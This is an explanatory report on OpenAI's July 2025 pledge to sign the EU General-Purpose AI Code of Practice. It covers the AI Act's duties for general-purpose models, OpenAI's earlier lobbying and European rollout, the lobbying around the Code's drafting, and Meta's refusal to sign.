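# OpenAI's July 2025 pledge to sign the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

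## What did OpenAI pledge, and what does signing the Code mean?

On 11 July 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it intended to sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is a voluntary guide to part of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It is for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, had published the final text the day before. According to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025), OpenAI was the second of the leading AI companies to commit to signing, after France's Mistral AI.

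OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that its signature was "subject to the current version being formally approved by the AI Board", which brings together representatives of the EU's member states. The Board and the Commission still had to decide whether the Code was adequate, meaning good enough for companies to rely on when showing that they comply with the Act. Because the pledge applied to the current version, OpenAI could still decline to sign if governments reopened the text.

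The Commission and the AI Board did not reopen the Code. The Commission found it adequate on 1 August 2025, three weeks after the pledge, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Board was to assess it separately. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the official web page for the Code, now lists both bodies as having confirmed the Code and includes OpenAI among the companies that have signed all of it.

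### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU. As a rough test, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of computing work) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

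Article 53 of the Act, which the public can read in the European Commission's *Article 53*, lays four duties on providers of such models:

- They must keep technical documentation on the model, including how they trained and tested it, and hand it over on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.
- They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
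- They need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect notices in which rightsholders reserve their rights.
- They must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training.

A provider from outside the EU, such as OpenAI, must also appoint a representative inside it.

Providers of a smaller group of models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have further duties. These models are so capable that their failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the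 threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not pose such risks.

*Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the additional duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave badly. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. OpenAI's leading models are among the most capable in the world, so the company has to plan for both articles.

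The Code's twelve commitments are spread over three chapters, which follow the same division. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for every provider of general-purpose models. The Transparency chapter includes a standard form for recording the documentation that Article 53 requires, and the Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies with systemic-risk models. It describes how to identify, evaluate and reduce large-scale risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. For the public summary of training content, providers use a separate template from the European Commission. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, in a process that the Commission says drew more than 1,400 participants.

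### What a signature changes

Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it has met its duties under the Act, but the Code adds no legal duties. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties, from the same dates.

Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still conclude that the provider has not done so. Many summaries overstate this by saying that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity", which in EU product law means that a product that follows an official standard counts as lawful unless the authorities show otherwise. Article 53(4) grants that presumption only to companies that follow European harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request. Nobody had finished such standards for general-purpose models when OpenAI made its pledge. Until a standard exists, providers "may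 rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, and Article 55 uses the same wording for models with systemic risk. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) explicitly distinguishes codes from standards and calls a code of practice a temporary tool.

Signing still has practical advantages. In its press release of 10 July, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the European Commission said signatories would have less administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. For companies that adhere to the Code, the Commission says it will focus on checking that they do what it describes. Other companies must report their own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" comparing those measures with the Code's, and warns that these companies may face more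 requests for information and for access to their models. The Code is therefore a standard of comparison even for companies that reject it, which makes it somewhat less voluntary in practice.

A company can also opt out of a chapter of the Code, though it then loses the benefit of signing for the duties that chapter covers. xAI, for instance, signed only the chapter on safety and security. In its answers to companies thinking of signing, the European Commission confirms that a signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and if it changes the text, it will invite signatories to sign again. OpenAI's insistence on the "current version" therefore matches how the arrangement works, since signing one version does not bind a company to later ones.

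The Commission promised that if signatories did not carry out every commitment straight away, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith for the first year and would not "reproach them for violating the AI Act". In its answers on signing, the Commission is slightly more guarded, writing that the AI Office "will not necessarily" regard such a company as having broken its commitments. The concession was limited, because the Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that it could take no enforcement action against anyone, signatory or not, before 2 August 2026. Beyond that, signatories could hope for close cooperation with the AI Office, so that their new models would reach the European market without delay.

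A signature could be worth the most money in reducing fines. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Article 101* requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code of practice into account when it sets the amount. The guidelines say only that it "may" treat implemented commitments as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. A company that signed and then did little would therefore have a weak case for a lower fine. Article 101 also doesn't specify that commitments must count in a company's favour, so a broken one might in principle count against it.

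### The timetable

The pledge fell near the start of a short run of dates that decided when all this would begin to matter.

| Date | What happened or is due |
| --- | --- |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 11 July 2025 | OpenAI announces that it intends to sign |
| 17 July 2025 | The AI Office invites providers to sign |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission finds the Code adequate; its announced date for naming the signatories |
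| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

On 17 July, the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) announced that the names of signatories would be published on 1 August, although companies could also sign later. OpenAI has since said that it was the first US-based developer to sign.

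The pledge has less immediate effect on models that OpenAI was already offering in Europe in July 2025, because they have until August 2027, the last date in the table, to comply. The Commission also does not require providers to retrain these models where that is impossible or the burden would be disproportionate. For newer models, the duties applied from August 2025, a year before the Commission could punish a breach. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn from the market. However, the Commission describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and keeps the formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough.

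### What the post was about

OpenAI's announcement contains very little of this. It opens with the intention to sign and the condition, and links to a separate primer on the Act, but most of the post is about Europe's economy. OpenAI presents signing the Code as a "springboard" for a campaign to build AI infrastructure, called the "OpenAI for Countries European Rollout". The company had started OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 to partner with governments on building data centres, training workers and supporting local start-ups.

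The post comes closest to discussing the Code's duties near the end, where OpenAI lists its existing safety work. The list includes its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its approach to deploying its most advanced models safely, and the system cards it publishes with major releases to describe their abilities and risks. It also includes a public page of safety test results, a network of outside testers, and the Model Spec, a document on how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI says signing "reinforces" many of these measures. That may well be fair for safety testing, where the Code requires things that OpenAI had done in some form for years. But the list includes no new practice that the Code would require, and it omits copyright and the reporting of serious incidents. The post mentions training data once, alongside energy, as one of AI's "raw materials" whose supply EU rules might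 affect.

OpenAI's announcement, made the day after the Code was published, did not go through the commitments one by one, and the company had no obligation to do so. It did use the announcement to criticise the kind of policy it was agreeing to follow. "Too often in Europe, the limelight has been taken by regulation," it wrote, before calling on Europe to "flip the script" in favour of people who build things. It asked the EU to assess how its rules affect the pace of AI adoption, and to make compliance with the Code and the Act "as simple and streamlined as possible" for home-grown start-ups and smaller businesses. OpenAI is neither a home-grown start-up nor a smaller business, but many such firms are its customers, and it said it would keep supporting their requests for simpler rules.

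The five parts of the growth campaign were data centres, education, partnerships with governments, start-up funds and wider use of AI. Some were offers of help and others were reports of work already under way, so they are not equally firm promises.

### What became of the European rollout

The clearest result is in education. OpenAI had said it was working with Estonia's government to bring ChatGPT Edu, a version of its chatbot for schools and universities, to secondary schools nationwide. In *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026), a policy paper from January 2026, OpenAI reported that around 20,000 Estonian students and 3,000 teachers had gained access from September 2025, along with training for the teachers. A smaller pilot was running in selected Greek upper-secondary schools. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure access, not how much pupils used the tool or whether they learned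 more with it. The Estonian project also predated the pledge, so it can hardly be credited to the Code.

On partnerships with governments, the January paper cites projects in Germany, Estonia, Greece, Ireland and Slovakia, and announces that more would follow during 2026 under the name "OpenAI for Europe". The projects range from data centres to skills training, which makes it hard to say whether they amount to the "new playbook" for public-private partnerships offered in the 2025 post.

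The start-up funds were the vaguest item. OpenAI said it was "interested in helping to raise" national funds with willing governments, which commits it to almost nothing. In its account six months later, OpenAI mentioned start-up partnerships and plans for start-up accelerators, which are programmes that coach young companies. Neither is a national fund of the kind the post described.

To widen the use of AI, the company had promised a policy hackathon with Allied for Startups in Brussels in September 2025. For more ideas on the subject, the January paper refers readers to a "Hacktivate AI" report, which appears from its name and topic to have come out of that event. By then OpenAI had also added free training, which was not in the post. The training, supported by Booking.com, was meant to reach 20,000 small and medium-sized businesses in several European countries.

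Data centres were the largest ambition and have progressed the most slowly. OpenAI said in the post that it had submitted expressions of interest to join consortiums for the EU's AI gigafactories, which are planned as very large, partly publicly funded computing centres for training and running AI models. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body that buys and runs supercomputers, is organising them. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*, that round drew 76 expressions of interest for 60 sites in 16 member states. It closed on 20 June 2025, so OpenAI had already taken this step when it published the post.

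The formal competition opened a year later. On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven gigafactories in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), with a deadline of 12 November and winners to be chosen in early 2027. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived by late October and that the deadline had moved to 3 December, almost a year and a half after OpenAI's post.

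Under preliminary terms, OpenAI could be a partner in an AI gigafactory consortium or perhaps a big customer, but it could not lead one. The terms appear in EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), slides from June 2026 with no legal force. The lead member of each consortium must be established in the EU and under European control. Companies from other OECD countries, which include the United States, may join. Large international cloud companies may also sign up as "anchor customers", which buy a good part of the computing power and so make the project easier to finance. Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton have formed one bidding group, according to Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. OpenAI is not in that group, and it is unclear whether it has a place in another bid.

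Nscale, a British data centre builder, was also OpenAI's partner in a private project that moved faster at first. Later in July 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, a data centre at Narvik that was to have 230 megawatts of capacity and 100,000 Nvidia processors by the end of 2026. OpenAI would be one of its first customers. The project was part of OpenAI for Countries, but it was separate from the EU's gigafactory scheme, and Norway is not in the EU. OpenAI still cited it in its January 2026 paper as an example of what the company had done for Europe.

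Three months later the plan had changed. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reported in April 2026 that Nscale had announced Microsoft would rent more than 30,000 processors at Narvik from 2027. OpenAI told the magazine that it was "moving ahead" in Norway and would get its computing power there through Microsoft, so it may well still use the site, but later than planned and no longer as a direct customer of Nscale. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused a sister project in Britain, also outside the EU, citing energy costs and regulation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*.

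## How does the pledge compare with OpenAI's earlier lobbying on the AI Act?

OpenAI was lobbying the EU over the AI Act before it released ChatGPT. In June 2022, three of its employees met European Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. That September, the company sent a seven-page paper to the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed the meeting and the paper, using documents that Perrigo obtained for TIME magazine through freedom of information requests. TIME published OpenAI's paper in full.

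The Act was still a draft. Its heaviest duties fell on high-risk systems, meaning those used in areas such as hiring and education. (Models with systemic risk are a separate category, added later.) Providers of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on matters such as human oversight, and show through a "conformity assessment" that they had done so. GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, had no single use, and legislators were debating how to treat systems like it.

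According to the Commission's record of the June meeting, OpenAI's staff worried that the Act would classify general-purpose systems as high-risk. An official who knew about the meeting told Perrigo that the staff had not said what good regulation would look like. The September paper was much more specific and made four main requests.

### The four requests of 2022

OpenAI's largest request was that general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk by default. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, had proposed exempting providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this rewarded providers for not studying misuse, since those that did would then have such reasons. It suggested exempting providers that ruled out high-risk uses, regularly assessed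 the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it. The point about incentives is a good one, but the proposal would also have kept OpenAI's systems out of the high-risk category based on precautions it said it was already taking.

The text that the European Parliament (2023) adopted on 14 June 2023 created separate duties for "foundation models", large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, rather than making general-purpose systems high-risk by default. Every provider of such a model would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, register the model in an EU database and keep its documentation for ten years. Torchio and Goodger (2025) explain in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* that the final Act of 2024 kept general-purpose models on a separate track, outside its main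 levels of risk. The Act also narrowed the duties, so that only providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce large-scale risks.

OpenAI also wanted legislators to drop an amendment from two parliamentary committees. The amendment would have classed a system as high-risk if it generated text that could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", or certain realistic audio and video of real people. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-3 and its image generator DALL-E could in theory produce such content, so both might become high-risk. It recommended relying instead on the draft's transparency rules, which required disclosure of AI-generated content. Parliament left the amendment out in June 2023 and applied transparency rules to generative models. Article 50(2) of the final Act similarly puts a transparency duty on providers of systems that generate synthetic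 text, images, audio or video, including general-purpose systems, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus Package Series*.

OpenAI had less success with its request on safety updates. The draft required a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. OpenAI asked for an exception for changes that make a system safer, such as quick updates to keep up with new forms of hate speech. Under its proposal, if a change proved harmful, the provider would have to undo it and go through an assessment before trying again. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that the rule might not affect it as a general-purpose provider, though it could slow applications built on its models. Parliament did not add the exception. It did exclude changes that the provider had foreseen in its initial risk assessment, which covers planned updates but not necessarily urgent fixes.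 The definition in the final Act is similar.

OpenAI's last request concerned education and employment. It accepted that systems that decide whom to hire should be high-risk, but argued that the draft's wording also covered trivial uses. For example, one of its customers used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions, which might count as "advertising vacancies", and help with writing exam questions might count as "assessing students". OpenAI proposed limiting the categories to systems that make decisions about people or evaluate their performance.

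Parliament both narrowed and widened the high-risk category. It replaced "advertising vacancies" with "placing targeted job advertisements", which would hardly cover help with a job description. It also decided that a listed use would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm, though a provider that considered its system harmless would have had to notify the authorities, who would then have had three months to object. But it extended the list to systems that "materially influence" decisions on hiring or admission, and to systems that detect cheating in exams.

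The final Act is easier on providers. The European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces the Act's exemption for a system that only performs "a preparatory task" for one of the listed assessments. Drafting exam questions for a teacher to edit would probably qualify. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. A provider that uses it must document its reasoning and register the system, but has to hand over the documents only if an authority asks for them.

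### Did OpenAI cause the changes?

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, told Perrigo in 2023 that OpenAI "got what they asked for." The text at the time did largely match OpenAI's requests, apart from the safety updates, but it is harder to show that OpenAI was the reason.

Google and Microsoft had already argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that choose to apply AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build general-purpose systems. The French proposal had also included an exemption before OpenAI wrote its paper. A month after the paper, the US government warned that making all general-purpose providers comply with the Act's risk-management duties would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers*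 (2022).

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) notes that its popularity took EU legislators by surprise. ChatGPT may well have changed this part of the Act more than OpenAI's own paper did, and toward more regulation, since OpenAI had not asked for new duties for foundation models in that paper.

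The strongest evidence that OpenAI directly influenced the Act is the exemption for minor uses in education and employment, for which OpenAI had supplied examples and wording. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, told Perrigo that an exemption added after the paper "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Still, the evidence is only that the exemption resembles OpenAI's proposal and came after it, and no official has said that the paper was the reason.

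Leufer's broader criticism was that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when they proposed making those measures a legal minimum. Chander said that OpenAI, like other large technology companies, had used talk of public benefit "to mask their financial interest in watering down the regulation". OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, to describe how it deployed systems such as GPT-3 safely, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. This explains why OpenAI wrote the paper, but not why so many of its suggestions would have reduced its own duties. Leufer's charge is a little too strong, because OpenAI did offer to make some of its practices a legal condition for avoiding the stricter category.

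OpenAI's lobbying contrasted most sharply with its public statements in May 2023. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. He also told reporters in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, of which he had "a lot" of criticisms. He soon retreated, saying the company had no plans to leave and would cooperate with the EU.

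### Who shaped the Code?

The final Act left much of the practical detail on general-purpose models to the Code, and lobbying shifted to the Code's drafting. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation of the drafting, based on interviews with insiders and leaked lobby papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, model providers could attend special workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups, and OpenAI was reportedly among those invited. The roughly 350 other organisations could not attend, and insiders said these organisations never received the minutes. In their own meetings, they had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft.

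The arrangement has some justification, since providers know their models best and the Act did not require the drafters to include civil society. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, which was true across the process as a whole.

Some of the lobbying seems to have worked. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become a risk that providers need not always assess, and the drafters made that change in the third draft. The drafters also weakened a duty to check the copyright status of third-party datasets, requiring only "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. Euronews (2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU also sent a letter objecting to the Code.

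OpenAI's own part is much less clear. The lobby papers that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes come from Google, Microsoft and Meta. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups had also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about consultancies that had helped run the drafting, but the business ties the groups had found were mainly to the largest technology companies. OpenAI's public message in spring 2025 was more general. Its first "EU Economic Blueprint" called on the EU to review and simplify its AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls on EU to Review, Simplify AI Rules*.

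Access seems to have become more unequal towards the end of the drafting. In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reported that a few unnamed leading US companies had held bilateral meetings with the Commission and had exclusive access to the latest text. When the Code came out, a group of members of the European Parliament complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft while Parliament had not been consulted. One of them, Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that providers had obtained "important concessions" and so had no excuse for failing to uphold the Code (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). He also credited legislators with securing provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

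The concession on whistleblowers matters particularly for OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. Earlier drafts protected them, but the final Code only refers to the existing EU whistleblower directive, which probably does not cover employees in the United States, according to Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*. Torchio and Goodger add that providers only have to give regulators full risk reports when they release a model, which may be too late to prevent harm. They also want the AI Office to add discrimination to the Code's list of systemic risks.

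Parts of the final text went against the industry, though. The drafters removed the two-tier list that had made some risks optional, and they required outside evaluation of most new models with systemic risk. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, still called the Code too prescriptive and said its rules on copyright complaints had got worse.

### What OpenAI did with its signature

A month after the pledge, OpenAI tried to use it to reduce its duties in California. On 11 August, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent Governor Gavin Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked the state to "consider frontier model developers compliant" with its requirements when they sign either a parallel framework such as the Code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI (2025)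 repeated the request in a public post the next day.

Lehane argued that California should avoid duplicating rules that existed elsewhere, and that a state could not match national bodies in testing that needs secret information or security expertise. He also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules designed for large ones. Duplication is a real problem, and the Code overlaps with what California was considering.

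Lehane was asking California to give a signature more weight than the EU does. Under his proposal, a developer would count as compliant in California "when they sign", whereas in the EU a signature alone does not establish compliance. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critic writing as nomadsvagabonds called the request regulatory arbitrage aimed at SB 53, a California bill on transparency for developers of advanced AI. Newsom signed that bill in September 2025. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incidents (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

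On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus on AI", a set of amendments to solve problems with applying the AI Act and to lighten its burden (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The EU adopted it in 2026. The changes include later dates for high-risk systems, two new prohibitions and more enforcement powers for the AI Office, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Enforcement for general-purpose models still began in August 2026. The Commission had also proposed giving generative systems already on the market until February 2027 to meet the transparency duty in Article 50(2), which would have helped OpenAI directly.

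OpenAI does not appear to have taken a public position on the omnibus, but it asked for simpler rules both before and after the pledge. Its "Hacktivate AI" report called for less red tape and more harmonised regulation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Hacktivate AI report urges Europe to cut red tape* pointed out that many of the report's recommendations would suit large technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attribute the omnibus largely to lobbying by such companies, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* names Meta and Google in its account of their analysis. The omnibus is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI in particular.

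### Did OpenAI change its position?

The pledge looks like a reversal of Altman's remark in London, but much less like a reversal of the white paper. In 2022 OpenAI asked legislators to keep its systems out of the high-risk category, not to leave them unregulated, and in June 2023 a spokesperson told TIME that the company supported a separate category for foundation models. The Code grew out of that separate category. Its safety chapter resembles, in outline, the conditions OpenAI had offered in exchange for an exemption, which were that providers regularly look for misuse and take measures against it. The main change is that the Commission now judges whether those measures are good enough, whereas OpenAI had wanted an exemption for providers that took "reasonable" steps.

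OpenAI accepted rules that had already become lighter, but it is less certain whether it helped to lighten them. On the Act, OpenAI made a written request and the text moved towards it on most points, but several other causes could explain the change. On the Code, there is evidence that OpenAI had access, but not of what it asked for. OpenAI benefited from the concessions either way, and by insisting on the "current version" it gave governments a reason not to reopen them.

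## Why did Meta refuse to sign?

On 18 July 2025, a week after OpenAI's pledge, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign the Code. He wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI."

As Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kaplan said the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and includes measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also predicted it would "throttle" work on the most advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that want to build on them. The claim that the Code exceeds the Act is the most serious legally, but Kaplan did not name any measure that does so.

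Kaplan did point to allies, a group of large European companies that had published an open letter to the Commission earlier that month. He put their number at 44, according to TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* lists managers from Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral among the signatories, who complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations". Silicon Canals reported that they wanted the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the Act's main duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, until practical standards and guidance were in place. The Commission refused almost at once. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 4 July, "There is no stop the clock," according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI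 Act implementation timeline*.

The letter supports Meta less than Kaplan suggested. It appeared by 3 July, a week before the Commission published the final Code, so the companies cannot have been objecting to that text. They were asking for more time to comply with the Act. Mistral also signed the letter (MLex, *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*, 2025), and it later committed to the Code before OpenAI did.

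### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

A code of practice is useful only if it adds detail that the law lacks. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, describes the Act's duties for general-purpose models as "high-level" and the Code as filling in the details. A measure goes too far only if it creates a new duty rather than explaining how to carry out an existing one. Kaplan gave no examples, so the fairest test is to examine the measures that other objectors had singled out, mainly on copyright and outside evaluation.

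Article 53 requires a copyright policy that covers, "in particular", notices in which rightsholders reserve their rights. The Code's copyright chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies this to web crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically. Signatories' crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file in which site owners list pages that crawlers should leave alone. This hardly goes beyond the Article, because obeying robots.txt is the most common way to do what it requires.

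Signatories also promise not to bypass paywalls or crawl websites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently and on a commercial scale. Article 53 mentions neither, but EU law permits copying content for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, only if the copier has lawful access to it. A policy for complying with that law would need some rule on paywalls anyway, and probably one on pirate sites.

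The measure on outputs is harder to derive from Article 53. Signatories must build in "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop a model from unlawfully reproducing protected training content, even when another company has built the product around the model. An objector can reasonably argue that Article 53 singles out the collection of training data, and that customers should answer for what their own products generate. The counterargument is that the words "in particular" make rights reservations only one part of a wider copyright policy, and that a model that reproduces protected works may put its provider in breach of copyright law. The chapter also requires a procedure for rightsholders' complaints, which Article 53 does not mention, though this is a fairly small burden for a company of Meta's size.

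The drafters tightened parts of the copyright chapter in the final text. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, points out that the previous draft required only "reasonable efforts" against infringing outputs. The final text also has a broader ban on circumventing technical protections. Meta could therefore complain that the chapter had become stricter for developers, but a text stricter than the last draft can still be within the Act.

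Meta has a better case on outside evaluation. Article 55 requires a provider's evaluations to reflect "the state of the art", but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to take part. The Act's preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing", which seems to give providers a choice, but the Code narrows that choice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe or the company has made reasonable efforts and cannot find evaluators. Signatories must also give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations and versions with the fewest safeguards.

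Industry had opposed this during the drafting. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access went far beyond existing norms and recommended other methods such as bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The final Code partly met this objection by requiring evaluators to follow strict security and confidentiality rules, but it kept the basic access requirement.

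The best legal argument for the requirement rests on the phrase "state of the art". If the leading developers already use outside testers, as OpenAI said it did in its July post, then a provider that tests only in-house may fall short of the Article itself. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the safety chapter said they dealt with "challenging legal constraints", so they were at least aware that the Act limited what they could write.

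A more general defence of the Code is that signing is voluntary. Regnier took this position in his reply to Meta, saying that companies that stay out "will have to demonstrate other means of compliance" and "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny", according to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*. A provider that considers outside evaluation excessive can therefore try to satisfy Article 55 in another way. Meta's best answer is that this choice is limited, because the Commission had said that the Code would be the benchmark for compliance, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reported. Any excessive requirement in the Code could therefore also affect companies that never signed it.

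Meta's phrase "far beyond" is too strong for the copyright measures, most of which follow from copyright law or the Article. It is easier to defend for outside evaluation, though the Code there specifies how to carry out an existing duty to test.

Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty also has some basis. The copyright chapter states that following it "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright", and signatories must check for themselves how each member state has implemented that law. A company could carry out every measure and still lose in court. But a company that refuses to sign runs the same risk, because the uncertainty comes from copyright law. The Code adds a smaller uncertainty by requiring signatories to respect not only robots.txt but also other machine-readable notices, once these are widely adopted and generally agreed in talks at EU level. In July 2025,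 a developer could not know exactly which notices it was promising to respect.

### What the other developers did

Google shared many of Meta's objections but signed anyway, and its views on the Code were about as close to Meta's as to OpenAI's. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google warned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". It was more specific than Kaplan, listing departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets. It also acknowledged that the final text was better than the early drafts.

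Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that it was "likely we will sign" but that the company still had to read the documents, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. He welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. Microsoft later signed the code.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the most positive about the Code. On 21 July it announced that it intended to sign and said the Code fitted its own values of transparency and safety, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It compared the safety chapter with its Responsible Scaling Policy, internal rules for assessing severe risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons.

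Meta could also have signed part of the code, but it rejected all three chapters. It could have signed only the safety and security chapter, as Elon Musk's xAI did, or signed the other two and avoided the commitment to outside evaluation.

In April 2026, the European Commission listed 28 full signatories, including Amazon and IBM. Meta was the most prominent American company missing, but China's Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list either.

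Companies could sign the code without liking the rules. Mistral had just asked for a two-year pause, Google repeated its criticisms in the post announcing its signature, and OpenAI complained about Europe's focus on regulation while pledging to sign. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what a company thinks of the Act. Refusing to sign also could not protect Meta from any slowdown that the Act itself would cause.

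### Why might OpenAI and Meta have chosen differently?

Meta's refusal was consistent with its public criticism of European rules before July 2025, which is the best-documented explanation for it. According to Engadget, the company had already called the AI Act "unpredictable" and accused it of "hampering innovation and holding back developers". In February 2025, its public policy director complained that products "get delayed or get watered down" because of European rules. OpenAI had also lobbied for lighter duties, but since Altman's retreat in 2023 it had said publicly that it would cooperate.

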